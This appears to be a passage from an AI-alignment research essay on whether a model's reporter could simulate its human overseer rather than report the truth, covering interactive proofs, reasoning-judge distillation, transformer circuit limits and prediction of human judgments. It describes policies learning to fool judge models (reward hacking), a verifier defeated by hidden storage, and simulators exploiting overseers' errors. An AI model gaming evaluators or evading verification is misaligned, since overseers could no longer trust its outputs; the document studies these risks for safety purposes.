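The prover again fixes a long record of the computation, encoded so that errors are easy to detect, but doesn't send it. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model as soon as the record is fixed, then asks for a few entries one at a time, restoring the snapshot before each new question. The restored model has no memory of earlier questions, so it can't adjust its replies to fit one another, as it could without the restores. The guarantee fails if the model can save information in storage that the snapshot doesn't cover.

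The table compares the resources required, ignoring logarithmic factors. The procedure takes n bits of input, produces m bits of output and sends ℓ questions to the oracle. D is the length of the longest chain of logic gates, and d is the number of stages in which questions depend on earlier answers.

| Protocol | Secure against | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, without cryptography | Any prover | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
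| Chen and colleagues, with cryptography | Efficient provers | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | Efficient provers | 1 | n |
| Guan and colleagues | Any prover the verifier can rewind | 1/ε | n + m + 1/ε |

The time in the last row excludes a one-time step in which the verifier reads the whole procedure, which takes time roughly proportional to the procedure's size. The prover's work is also proportional to that size, plus a term of about 1/ε. One run accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3. With ε at 1%, each run takes 180 questions, and 26 runs reduce that probability below 2^−40.

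Guan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST handwritten digits, with a judge like the one in the 2018 debate experiment. A procedure showed the judge six random bright pixels of an image at a time and reported whether a majority of the judge's verdicts favored a given digit. The number of these views ranged from 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million).

The verifier needed a median of about 76 questions at every size, with an error below 2^−40. The number stayed flat because robustness did not change with size. A typical procedure had an ε of about 0.31, so each random check missed a false record with a probability of at most 0.69, and 0.69^77 is below 2^−41. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the procedure directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long. The comparison understates how much time the verifier could save, because the judge's answers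 came from a precomputed table, and in practice getting those answers would probably take most of the time.

Guan and colleagues chose 50 images on which the procedure was already fairly robust, so the experiment doesn't show that robustness is common. They also point out that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The proof is useful for procedures that process the answers further or use early answers to choose later questions.

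### Sensitive processes and robust ones

An overseer that is hard to guess and an overseer that is easy to check seem to need opposite properties. Consider again the procedure that accepts if the number of yes answers is even, this time with only 20 questions. Suppose a reporter predicts each of the expert's answers with 92% accuracy and its errors are independent. It then predicts the output correctly with probability

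(1 + 0.84^20)/2 ≈ 51.5%.

A reporter that makes small errors in predicting the expert can predict almost nothing about the output. But a verifier has to ask nearly all the questions to check the output, as the impossibility result showed. The labels are also nearly useless, because if the expert answered the same 20 questions a month later and changed 8% of the answers at random, the two outputs would agree only 51.5% of the time.

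If a procedure is 10%-robust, however, a reporter that guesses at least 90% of the expert's answers correctly in a given run can substitute its guesses for the real answers and get exactly the same output. This follows from the definition of robustness. The reporter never consults the expert, though it still has to carry out the rest of the procedure.

It can skip most of that for a majority vote too. With an ε of 0.31, about 81% of the digit judge's verdicts agree with the majority, so a single random view gives the right output about 81% of the time, and the majority of eleven random views does so about 99% of the time.

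Robustness does not imply predictability, for two reasons. One is that the reporter still needs a sample of the oracle's judgments. Suppose that 80% of a large panel of experts agree on every contract, but which side they take is as random as a coin flip. The panel's majority verdict is robust. A reporter that can question eleven of the experts about a contract will predict the verdict about 99% of the time, but one that can't question any will be right only half the time. Reporters usually can't question people before answering, so they have to rely on patterns learned in training. Rough patterns are enough to predict a robust verdict, but there may not be any to learn.

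The other gap is that a small sample may be no help in predicting the output, even when the procedure is very robust. Suppose an oracle holds the values of a polynomial at the points 1 to 4,000, modulo the prime 4,001. The polynomial has 1,000 random coefficients, and the procedure has to find its value at 0. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than 999 points, so the procedure can recover the right one even if 1,500 of the 4,000 values are wrong, which makes it 37.5%-robust. With a prover's help, a verifier can check the output by asking 130 questions, five in each of 26 runs, with a chance of error below 2^−40. Yet someone who has seen any 999 of the values has only a 1 in 4,001 chance of guessing the output.

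So no theorem rules out an overseer that is both checkable and unpredictable. The polynomial example is both because its oracle was designed around an error-correcting code. Reviewers' opinions about a program don't form such a code and look much more like votes, for which a sample is informative.

When the oracle is a person, these protocols share a problem with debate. The honest prover needs the answer to every question the procedure asks, which meant up to 67 million answers in the digit experiment. A real prover would have to predict most of these answers, so training it to pass the spot checks would train a human simulator. Requiring signed answers stops the prover from substituting predictions, since it can't forge a signature, but then people must answer every question.

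Robustness may still help truthful reporting. Suppose a procedure is 5%-robust and gives the right verdict whenever its answers are true. If people get 3% of the questions wrong in each run, replacing their answers with true ones changes no verdict. The direct translator then matches every label, and scattered human mistakes no longer give the simulator an advantage. The simulator also matches every label, so a computation-time penalty would have to separate the two, but robustness has made simulation easier.

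This benefit disappears when the mistakes are concentrated. If a thief has tampered with the SmartVault's camera in a way that no person understands, people may be wrong about nearly every question relevant to the diamond. An interactive proof would then correctly establish that people would conclude the diamond is safe.

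## Distilling a step-by-step evaluator into a single-pass one

Experiments can also test whether a network can predict the result of a long piece of reasoning without working through it. Researchers let a language model reason in writing before it gives a verdict, then train a second copy to give the same verdict immediately, without the written reasoning. This is a form of *distillation*, training one model to reproduce another's outputs. If the copy succeeds, computation done in advance during training has replaced the written reasoning, as amortized prediction requires.

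### Meta's 2024 experiments

Yu, Xu and colleagues ran this test at Meta in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). In psychology, System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow and deliberate. They used "System 2" for any method in which a language model generates intermediate text before its answer, and "System 1" for answering directly. The teacher and the student were both Llama-2-70B-chat, so a difference in model size can't explain the results.

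The method doesn't need correct answers:

1. Run the slow method on a set of questions.
2. Throw away the reasoning and keep the final answers.
3. Drop any question on which the slow method is inconsistent, either because repeated runs produce no majority answer or because the answer changes when the options change places.
4. Train the model to give the remaining answers directly.

One of the slow methods, Branch-Solve-Merge, compares two responses to a user's question. The model lists criteria that suit the question, scores the responses on each criterion separately, and averages the scores. Yu and colleagues ran it on 19,672 pairs of responses, presenting each pair in both orders, and trained the distilled judge on the pairs in which the same response won both times. They then tested the judge on new pairs from the same source.

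| Judge | Agreement with people | Pairs where order changed the verdict | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, before distillation | 32.0% | 56.7% | 4 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 49.1% | 30.4% | 2,118 |
| Direct verdict, after distillation | 58.4% | 12.2% | 4 |

The distilled judge generated about 1/500 as many tokens as its teacher and agreed with people more often. It also agreed with people more often on MT-bench, a benchmark from outside the training data (72.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the teacher).

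The student must have disagreed with its teacher, in at least one order, on at least 18.2% of pairs, because the teacher's verdict depended on the order in 30.4% of pairs and the student's in only 12.2%. The filter probably explains much of this disagreement, because it removed the training pairs on which the teacher was inconsistent. Filtering an overseer's labels in this way makes them more reliable, but it probably also makes the overseer easier to predict.

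The method failed on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With written reasoning, the model solved 52.8% of the test problems. After training on 7,461 of its own answers without the reasoning, it solved 7.1%, no better than the 7.6% it solved without this training when the prompt included eight sample questions with answers. Too little training probably doesn't explain the failure, since the math training run processed about twice as many tokens as the judge's training run.

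The distilled judge did improve at evaluating answers to math questions, with 77.0% agreement with people, compared with 61.7% for Branch-Solve-Merge. Picking the answer that people prefer doesn't always require solving the problem, so a verdict on an answer can be much easier to predict than the answer itself.

A penalty on tokens would treat the two cases very differently. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, the distilled judge beats its teacher at every λ, because it is both shorter and more accurate. On GSM8K, written reasoning took 270 tokens and the distilled model 18, so reasoning wins until

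λ = (0.528 − 0.071) / (270 − 18) ≈ 0.0018 per token.

### Hidden steps in place of written ones

Later methods do better on mathematics, mostly by hiding the steps instead of removing them. Yu and colleagues mention one exception, a 2024 method that gradually deletes the written steps during training. It did much better than deleting them all at once, but worse than written reasoning.

In the more common approach, described in *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026), the model replaces a written step with a latent token, a list of numbers that it computes in one pass and then feeds back as input. In *SIM-CoT* (2025), a small model, GPT-2, solved more grade-school problems with latent tokens than with written steps, which no earlier trained method of this kind had achieved. *LoRi* (Solgi, Tian and Zhang, 2026) reports that hidden reasoning often performs worse than written reasoning, though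 its own method comes close to matching it. *TAC-CoT* (2026) hides the reasoning but keeps the model's calls to outside tools in writing.

A model that uses ten latent tokens still makes several passes in sequence. These results suggest that much of the written text is unnecessary, which gives a simulator a useful shortcut, but they don't show that a single pass is enough.

### Reward models that score at once and reward models that reason

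In reinforcement learning, developers often use a *reward model* to score a language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual design, a scalar reward model, produces its score in one pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that developers take a language model, remove the part that chooses the next token, and add a layer that turns the model's final internal state into a number r. They then train it on pairs of responses, using the formula

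P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Scores of 3 and 2 give a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 13 and 12, because only the difference matters.

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, while a scalar reward model gives a score in a single pass. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds from the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same 43,201 examples. They tested both on held-out examples from the same sources and on two outside benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether an evaluator notices small differences in content and ignores differences in style. PPE Correctness uses difficult problems that require careful reasoning.

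| Test | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples (rank correlation) | 0.673 | 0.588 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 75.7% | 81.3% |
| RM-Bench, math | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| RM-Bench, code | 65.0% | 66.4% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| PPE Correctness, overall | 65.8% | 64.0% |
| PPE Correctness, math | 76.1% | 85.6% |

The rank correlation is 1 if the model orders the responses exactly as the labels do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. By this measure, the single-pass model was better on the kind of data it had trained on, even though Lee and colleagues had already removed the 40% of examples that small networks predicted best from surface features of the text. On unfamiliar data, reasoning helped a great deal in math and very little in code, and the single-pass model did slightly better on safety.

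*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found a similar split on longer responses. Single-pass classifiers led overall, but most scored only about 70% on math reasoning, where generative models did better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) offers one likely reason. A preference label records which response won but not why, so a model that doesn't reason tends to learn surface features that merely correlate with winning.

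### What the gap measures

Suppose two models learn to predict the same evaluator. One reasons before answering and disagrees with the evaluator on 10% of cases, while the other answers in a single pass and disagrees on 15%. The five-percentage-point difference estimates how much of the evaluator's reasoning cannot be compressed into one pass. If the difference were zero, reasoning at length would give a reporter no advantage in predicting that evaluator.

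The estimate can be too high, because a larger model or better training might reduce the single-pass model's errors. It can also be too low if the reasoning model is poor. Lee and colleagues built a third model that writes out its reasoning and then produces a score with a scalar layer. It scored 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.1% on PPE Correctness. Reasoning therefore appears to lower the PPE Correctness result by 1.8 points when the model writes its score as text, but to raise it by 6.3 points when a scalar layer produces the score. Each figure comes from a single training run.

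Most published comparisons also mix models of different sizes trained on different data. Lee and colleagues list two versions of one generative reward model, J1, which scored 73.4% on RM-Bench with 8 billion parameters and 82.7% with 70 billion. That difference is larger than the overall gap of 5.6 points between their own scalar and generative models. Scores also depend on the benchmark. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists a scalar model with 27 billion parameters that scores 93.8% on RewardBench but 67.3% on RM-Bench. Even on the same benchmark, papers can report different scores for what appears to be the same model. SteerLM-RM, with 70 billion parameters, scores 52.5% on RM-Bench in *Think Twice* and 72.2% in Lee and colleagues' table.

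*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested the same judges with limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens, so differences in size and training did not affect the comparison. The judges assessed whether a student model's answer was correct. On general questions, 8 of 13 judges did better with the longer limit. It raised one 4-billion-parameter judge's score from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to. On math, however, 8 of the 13 did better with the 10-token limit.

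Laddha and colleagues gave the judges the correct answer, so judging a math solution mostly meant comparing two numbers. This may explain why their result looks like the opposite of the reward-model results, where reasoning helped most in math. How well an evaluation can be distilled into a single pass therefore depends on the information the evaluator is given as well as on the subject. A direct translator may have a similar advantage over a simulator if the predictor's state already contains the answer.

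Some models need written reasoning less than others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges generally became less consistent when they had to give verdicts without explanations, but a few of the strongest models held steady or improved slightly on hard comparisons. The reward model in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) runs five quick attempts in parallel and uses their agreement to decide whether to reason at length. A reporter could likewise save computation by simulating the overseer's full reasoning only on questions where a quick guess is unreliable.

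### Accurate until something searches for its errors

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of predicting an evaluator. The evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, a model that reasons in writing, and it scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples. Some learned to output only the score, while others also learned to reproduce the evaluator's reasoning and were then trained further with rewards for accurate scores.

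Before this training, the models generally agreed with the evaluator more when they reasoned. Afterward, reasoning made much less difference to agreement on 738 held-out examples. By that test, a single pass captured most of the benefit of reasoning.

Liu, Yu and colleagues then used the small judges as reward models to train other language models for up to 1,200 steps. With single-pass judges, the small judge's scores kept rising while those from gpt-oss-120b began to fall, because the models in training had learned to produce answers that the small judge overrated. This happened even with a 14-billion-parameter single-pass judge, whereas models trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge received high scores from both that judge and gpt-oss-120b.

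The trained models had learned to fool gpt-oss-120b as well, so those high scores aren't evidence of good answers. The reasoning judge had apparently copied the evaluator closely enough to share its weaknesses, as a human simulator shares the weaknesses of the overseer.

Some of the reasoning judges' advantage came from their training data. A single-pass judge was trained on one digit per example, while a reasoning judge was also trained on the evaluator's full chain of thought. Judges trained to reason without the evaluator's chain of thought were less effective. Single-pass judges still did worse than reasoning judges when given criteria written by the evaluator, and reasoning judges did better when allowed to think for longer.

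The contrast between the held-out examples and the later training resembles the earlier one between ordinary and adversarial code. Developers could try to use this contrast by searching for questions on which a single-pass simulator fails, having the overseer label them, and adding them to the training set. They would need many labels that take a lot of work to produce, and the simulator would learn from each batch. The overseer would also have to be right on the new questions, or training on them would penalize the translator too.

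### Measuring what a model can solve without writing

A model's ability to answer hard problems immediately limits how much of an overseer's reasoning it could replace in a single pass. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, ryan_greenblatt measures this ability using easy math problems that the model must answer immediately, without chain of thought (CoT), meaning written reasoning. The model's time horizon is how long people would need for problems that it gets right half the time. A model with a two-minute horizon, for instance, could replace about two minutes of human work on about half of such problems.

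Some experiments add filler after the problem, such as the numbers from 1 to N, to give the model more computation before it answers. If accuracy improves, the cause may be the extra computation or just the change in the prompt's wording.

Latent tokens make "without writing" harder to define, since a model could use them to reason at length without producing readable text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring the longest chain of computation that never passes through something a person could read, such as a written token. Writing a token ends the chain, so a model that feeds itself latent tokens instead builds a longer one.

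For an overseer, these measures are only a rough guide, because predicting a verdict can take much less work than solving the problem.

### What one pass through a transformer can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process their input in a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens at once, so a model with 96 layers performs 96 steps in sequence, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

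Theorists describe this limit with logic circuits. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between its input and its output. *TC0* is the class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth stays constant and their size grows at most polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Besides the three basic kinds of logic gate (AND, OR and NOT), these circuits may contain majority gates, which output 1 only when the 1s they receive outnumber the 0s. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that one pass through a transformer lies in TC0 if the number of layers and the numerical precision are fixed and the width grows at most polynomially.

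Every problem in TC0 has a fast parallel solution and so belongs to NC. A P-complete problem, such as predicting Rule 110, can be in NC only if P and NC are equal. Unless they are, no transformer of this kind can solve a P-complete problem in one pass for inputs of every length.

A network with a fixed number of layers seems unable to solve even some problems that have fast parallel solutions. Suppose the task is to work out the final arrangement of five cups after n shuffles. Each shuffle is one of 120 permutations. Combining the shuffles in pairs takes three rounds for 8 shuffles and ten rounds for 1,024, so the number of rounds grows with n. A network with a fixed number of layers would apparently have to store the results of long sequences instead, and there are about 6 × 10^20 possible sequences of ten shuffles. A recurrent network, which updates its state after every shuffle, needs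 only a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, but it takes n steps.

The usual definition of TC0 also requires that a simple program can construct each circuit. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues explain that without this rule, someone could hide a huge computation inside a small circuit that takes a very long time to find. Training a network may do this, so the assumption that P and NC differ doesn't by itself rule out a small, shallow network that solves P-complete problems but takes enormous computation to find. Theorists expect that no such network exists, but nobody has proved it.

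### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues propose that for many important problems, progress requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They call this the *Serial Scaling Hypothesis* and first illustrate it with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so extra helpers save little time.

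The examples given by Liu, Preechakul and colleagues include cellular automata and the motion of many interacting bodies. Idealized billiard balls can be arranged to carry out any computation, so a method that predicts them accurately would also have to predict arbitrary programs. They also construct problems of choosing actions over many steps in which even an approximately optimal policy requires sequential computation.

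They also argue that answering math questions is probably sequential, because each quantity in a solution depends on earlier ones. This resembles the circuit value problem, which asks for a circuit's output on a given input and is P-complete. As evidence, they cite experiments in which one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens.

However, the theory doesn't explain the failure on GSM8K. A grade-school problem takes only a few steps, while Llama-2-70B has 80 layers. More likely, a good single-pass method is possible, but training on answers alone didn't find it.

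Video prediction is the example closest to the SmartVault. A model that keeps track of every object, including those out of view, can predict the next frame with a short computation, but a model that loses track must go back to the last reliable observation and replay everything since. A direct translator can read the current positions from the predictor's state, while a simulator that begins with the video may have to do the replay. The translator could therefore succeed in some cases where the simulator would fail if the reporter gets only one pass.

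This advantage matters only if the labels depend on the replay, and the answers of a person who just watches the screen do not.

### Ways around the bound

A reporter that is allowed to write out its reasoning is not limited by the TC0 bound. If the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, a transformer can solve every problem in P. A 96-layer transformer takes about 3.1 million sequential steps to generate 32,768 tokens, compared with 96 for a single pass. Latent tokens can also add sequential steps, so developers who rely on the bound would have to prohibit both latent tokens and written reasoning. However, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues prove that a diffusion model stays within TC0, even though it refines its output over many rounds, if its network does and the size of the output is fixed.

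The bound also concerns the worst case. For example, it can be P-complete to predict exactly the output of circuits whose final gate outputs 1 if any of ten smaller circuits does. But if each smaller circuit independently outputs 1 on half of the inputs, the whole circuit outputs 1 on 1,023 of every 1,024 inputs, so a reporter that always answers "1" will almost never be wrong. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, or may give a good enough approximation.

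Verdicts are especially easy to guess this way, because they often correlate with features that a model can detect immediately. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues suggest that language models learn both quick heuristics and slower, more general methods, and use the heuristics when they have too little computation for the general methods. A strict limit on a reporter's steps might therefore prevent it from simulating the overseer's full reasoning but lead it to guess the verdict from heuristics instead.

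The limit would also apply to the translator. If finding the diamond in the predictor's state takes a long chain of steps, a single-pass translator can't do it, and the reporter may be able to do no better than guess the overseer's verdict.

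## Predicting what people conclude after deliberating

The evaluators in those experiments were language models, which researchers could rerun as often as they liked. Most plans for overseeing AI ultimately depend on people, who may think for an hour, look things up and argue with one another before they answer. If a network can predict what they will conclude from the question alone, asking them to think longer won't protect them from being simulated.

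### A person with pencil and paper

In the worst case, human deliberation has no general shortcut. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any algorithm by hand, and Alan Turing based his 1936 definition of computation on a clerk doing this. Theorems about computers therefore apply to some questions people are asked. One is the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that any program using sufficiently fewer steps than the person does will get some of these questions wrong.

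But these guarantees are stated in numbers of steps, and people can carry out very few. Suppose an overseer has to find the color of a Rule 110 cell after 1,000 steps, which takes about a million cell updates. Working by hand at one update per second, eight hours a day, the overseer would need 35 days, while a laptop would need milliseconds. Someone who did this as a full-time job for forty years would finish about 290 million updates. At three computer operations per update, that is about 870 million operations, so a reporter with the billion-operation budget from the engineer example could repeat all forty years of work for each verdict.

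People also do a lot of thinking that they never write down, such as sensing that an argument is weak. This thinking may take far more computation, but no one has proved that it can't be shortened. If a person answers a question purely by following an algorithm, the developers could run the algorithm without the person. Only experiments can address the part of deliberation that matters for oversight.

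### Judgments after seconds and after minutes

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how predictable considered judgments are. They collected more than 25,000 judgments from over 800 people on two tasks. In the Fermi task, people compared quantities without looking anything up, for instance judging whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a politician's or journalist's statement was true and could search the web.

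Each answer was a probability, which people could revise twice. On Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 for a medium one and another 180 for a slow one. On Politifact questions, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People therefore had about four minutes in total to reach a slow judgment on a Fermi question and eight on a Politifact question, though they could stop sooner. Ought ran the project with the Oxford researchers, and its *Predicting Slow Judgments* compares the task to the early stages of distilling an overseer.

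The algorithms had to predict a particular person's slow judgment on a particular question. They could learn from other people's judgments on that question and from the same person's judgments on other questions. They usually didn't have the person's first impression, because Evans and colleagues removed the fast judgment 80% of the time and always removed the medium one. The table gives the mean squared difference between predicted and actual probabilities.

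| Method | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Pooled regression (best method) | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| True answer, stated with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| People's average judgment, given the true answer | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The best method pooled everyone's judgments on the same question, ignoring who made them and what the question was about. On Fermi questions, its squared error was 29% lower than that of always guessing 50%, but on Politifact it was only 10% lower. Its typical miss on Fermi questions, measured as the square root of that error, was about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for the constant guess.

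The last two rows come from methods that were given the right answers. Stating the truth with certainty did worse than guessing 50%, because people are seldom certain. Adjusting for people's usual confidence reduced the error to 0.112 on Politifact, lower than every method that learned only from human judgments. Knowing the truth therefore helped more in predicting considered judgments about political claims than knowing what other people had said, while the reverse was true for Fermi questions. This is a rough real-world counterpart of the comparison between a direct translator and a human simulator, although the adjusted method also needs to know how confident people usually are.

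Evans and colleagues warn against relying on their data. Fast and slow judgments were more alike than they had hoped, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. The median participant answered only five questions. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms could not learn much from the wording, and the language models of the time overfitted. *Agree or Disagree* reports similar trouble with a larger dataset, which had over 100,000 judgments on more than 2,000 assertions. Its best predictions of individuals' judgments only slightly beat a majority baseline.

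These weak results are therefore little evidence of what a current model could do. More usefully, the data show that people often started near 50% and moved toward one side as they thought, while confident first answers were less likely to change. A confident first answer is thus a quick guide to the considered verdict, and deliberation adds most when people start out unsure.

### Juries and courts

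Juries deliberate for longer, and about more serious matters. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel used interviews with jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct the first ballot. According to *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), the verdict favored by the majority on that ballot became the jury's verdict more than 90% of the time. *Jury Decision Making* itself reviews 206 studies published between 1955 and 1999, and reports that juries reverse the initial majority in about one in ten trials.

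Waters and Hans found a similar pattern in later data. Their paper, *A Jury of One*, analyzed 367 felony trials held in four American courts around 2000 and 2001. Juries convicted 89% of the time when a substantial majority (at least 8 of 12, for example) initially favored conviction, and acquitted 87% of the time when a similar majority favored acquittal. The rest of these juries reached the opposite verdict or no verdict.

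Individual jurors were much less steady than juries. About 62% reported changing their minds at least once during the case, and 24% did so during deliberation. In 38% of juries, at least one juror would privately have decided differently from the jury. Someone predicting only the jury's verdict can ignore most of these changes of mind.

Predicting a verdict from the jury's first ballot still requires twelve people to sit through the trial, and some juries discuss the evidence before they vote, so this method skips only the last stage of the process. A judge who hears the same evidence but takes no part in the deliberation is closer to an outside predictor. Kalven and Zeisel asked judges which verdict they favored in about 3,500 trials, and the judge's choice matched the jury's in 78% of them.

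The first ballot's success in predicting verdicts also doesn't prove that deliberation has no effect. Devine and colleagues describe an experiment in which two members of a two-thirds majority argued for the other side. Jurors then changed their minds in line with the number of arguments for each verdict, not the original split. Perhaps the larger faction usually wins because it usually brings more arguments. *Hung Juries Are They a Problem*, which draws on the project that supplied Waters and Hans with their data, holds that deliberating has "a profound effect on the final verdict," whereas Kalven and Zeisel thought the outcome was almost settled beforehand. Both readings fit the same numbers. If deliberation changes one verdict in ten, it matters a great deal to defendants, but a reporter that ignored it would lose only ten percentage points of accuracy.

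Forecasts of court rulings show how accurate a predictor can be from base rates alone. Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights from short sequences of words, with an average accuracy of 75%, or 70% for future cases. Chen (2018), in *Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights discussion*, pointed out that about 80% of the rulings found a violation, so always guessing "violation" would do better. That criticism holds only if the test cases had the same mix of outcomes as the court's rulings overall. On an evenly balanced test, the constant guess would score 50%, and the word sequences would have been informative. But a reporter trained on the court's actual rulings could reach about 80% accuracy by always guessing "violation", without knowing anything about the case.

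### Language models trained to predict people

Reward models already predict which answers people prefer. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models to predict a much wider range of human choices. The best known is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Psych-101, a written record of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments.

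Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of training better than specialized psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average loss was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialized models, which means it typically gave the choice a person made a 64% chance instead of 57%.

A small model can also predict familiar kinds of choice. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models on the same data and found that one with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur. Because the computation for each word grows roughly with the number of parameters, the small model needs only about a hundredth as much as the reproduction. On 18 experiments unlike those in training, larger models were clearly better, and only three of the fourteen beat the best model that had received no training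 on human choices. The low-compute predictor therefore did well on familiar experiments and poorly on new ones, just as the low-compute guesses in the engineer example did well on ordinary code and poorly on adversarial code.

Several critics argue that Centaur predicts people's choices without understanding what they are doing. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced each task's instructions with an instruction to always output the letter J. A model that followed instructions would have answered J every time and stopped matching people's choices. Centaur kept predicting the participants' choices. It did worse than with the real instructions but still beat the specialized models on all four tasks tested. On two of the tasks, it beat them even when given only the participant's earlier choices.

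*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* makes a similar case. Broader tests by Oh and Gobet partly contradict it. When they hid the content of the stimuli and feedback across 27 experiments, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and performed below chance, so a participant's past choices were not enough to predict well.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as moving toward a model of behavior without cognition. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. These are serious objections to a theory of cognition, but they don't give someone trying to protect an overseer a reason to worry less, because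 a human simulator only has to match behavior.

A different criticism helps the defense more. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between predicting a person's next choice, given all their previous ones, and generating a whole series of choices without a person's choices to go on. In one of the paper's tasks, the first of two options gives a reward 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the odds swap after 50 trials. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts most of an adaptable person's choices, but when it runs on its own choices, it never switches options. Centaur predicted people's choices on this task well, yet in some runs on its own choices it never switched either. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike results from such runs, including on a second task where Namazova and colleagues found clear departures from human behavior.

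A reporter that has to predict the end of an hour's deliberation has no access to the steps in between, so it can't use the person's latest move as Centaur does. It would have to generate the steps itself or predict the conclusion directly. Centaur's training also included little long deliberation, since Psych-101 consists largely of simple repeated decisions. Its closest test was a set of logic problems based on a law school admission exam, a type of reasoning that Binz and colleagues had kept out of its training. It typically gave people's answers a probability of 19%, a modest improvement on the original Llama model's 15%. The 19% is not comparable with the earlier 64%, because problems with more answer options produce lower figures.

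### The noise ceiling

Proof systems that treat human judgment as an oracle assume that a person always answers the same question the same way. Real people contradict themselves, and the randomness in their answers limits how accurate any predictor can be. This limit is called the *noise ceiling*.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured people's consistency directly. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They also completed surveys and experiments, and repeated the main measures two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answer to each of 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, without showing the model that answer.

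| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude, given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Claude's accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 79.5% for people's own consistency. Dividing the first by the second gives 92%, but this ratio is too flattering, because always giving the most common answer, which is 59.3% accurate, would score 75% by the same measure. Measuring the gain over that baseline is more informative. Of the 20.2 points between the baseline and people's own consistency, Claude gained 13.5, or about two-thirds, and the specially trained model gained 15.9, or nearly four-fifths.

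Retest agreement is not quite the ceiling, either. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question nine times in ten, depending on mood. Two of their answers agree with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%,

but a predictor that always says "yes" is right 90% of the time. It matches the person more often than the person does. If people instead answered some questions the same way every time and flipped a coin on the rest, the best accuracy would equal the retest agreement. For yes-or-no questions with 79.5% agreement, the ceiling lies somewhere between 79.5% and about 88%, depending on how the inconsistency is spread. This calculation treats both answers as independent draws from fixed habits. If some people really changed their views in those two weeks, the ceiling for predicting their first answers could be higher still.

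Inconsistency does not protect an overseer, because it raises the loss of every reporter, including the translator, just as the engineer's coin flips do. Deliberation that is hard to predict could lie only in the gap between a quick guess and the ceiling, and part of that gap may come from missing information about the person. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews directly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and provided a basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten.

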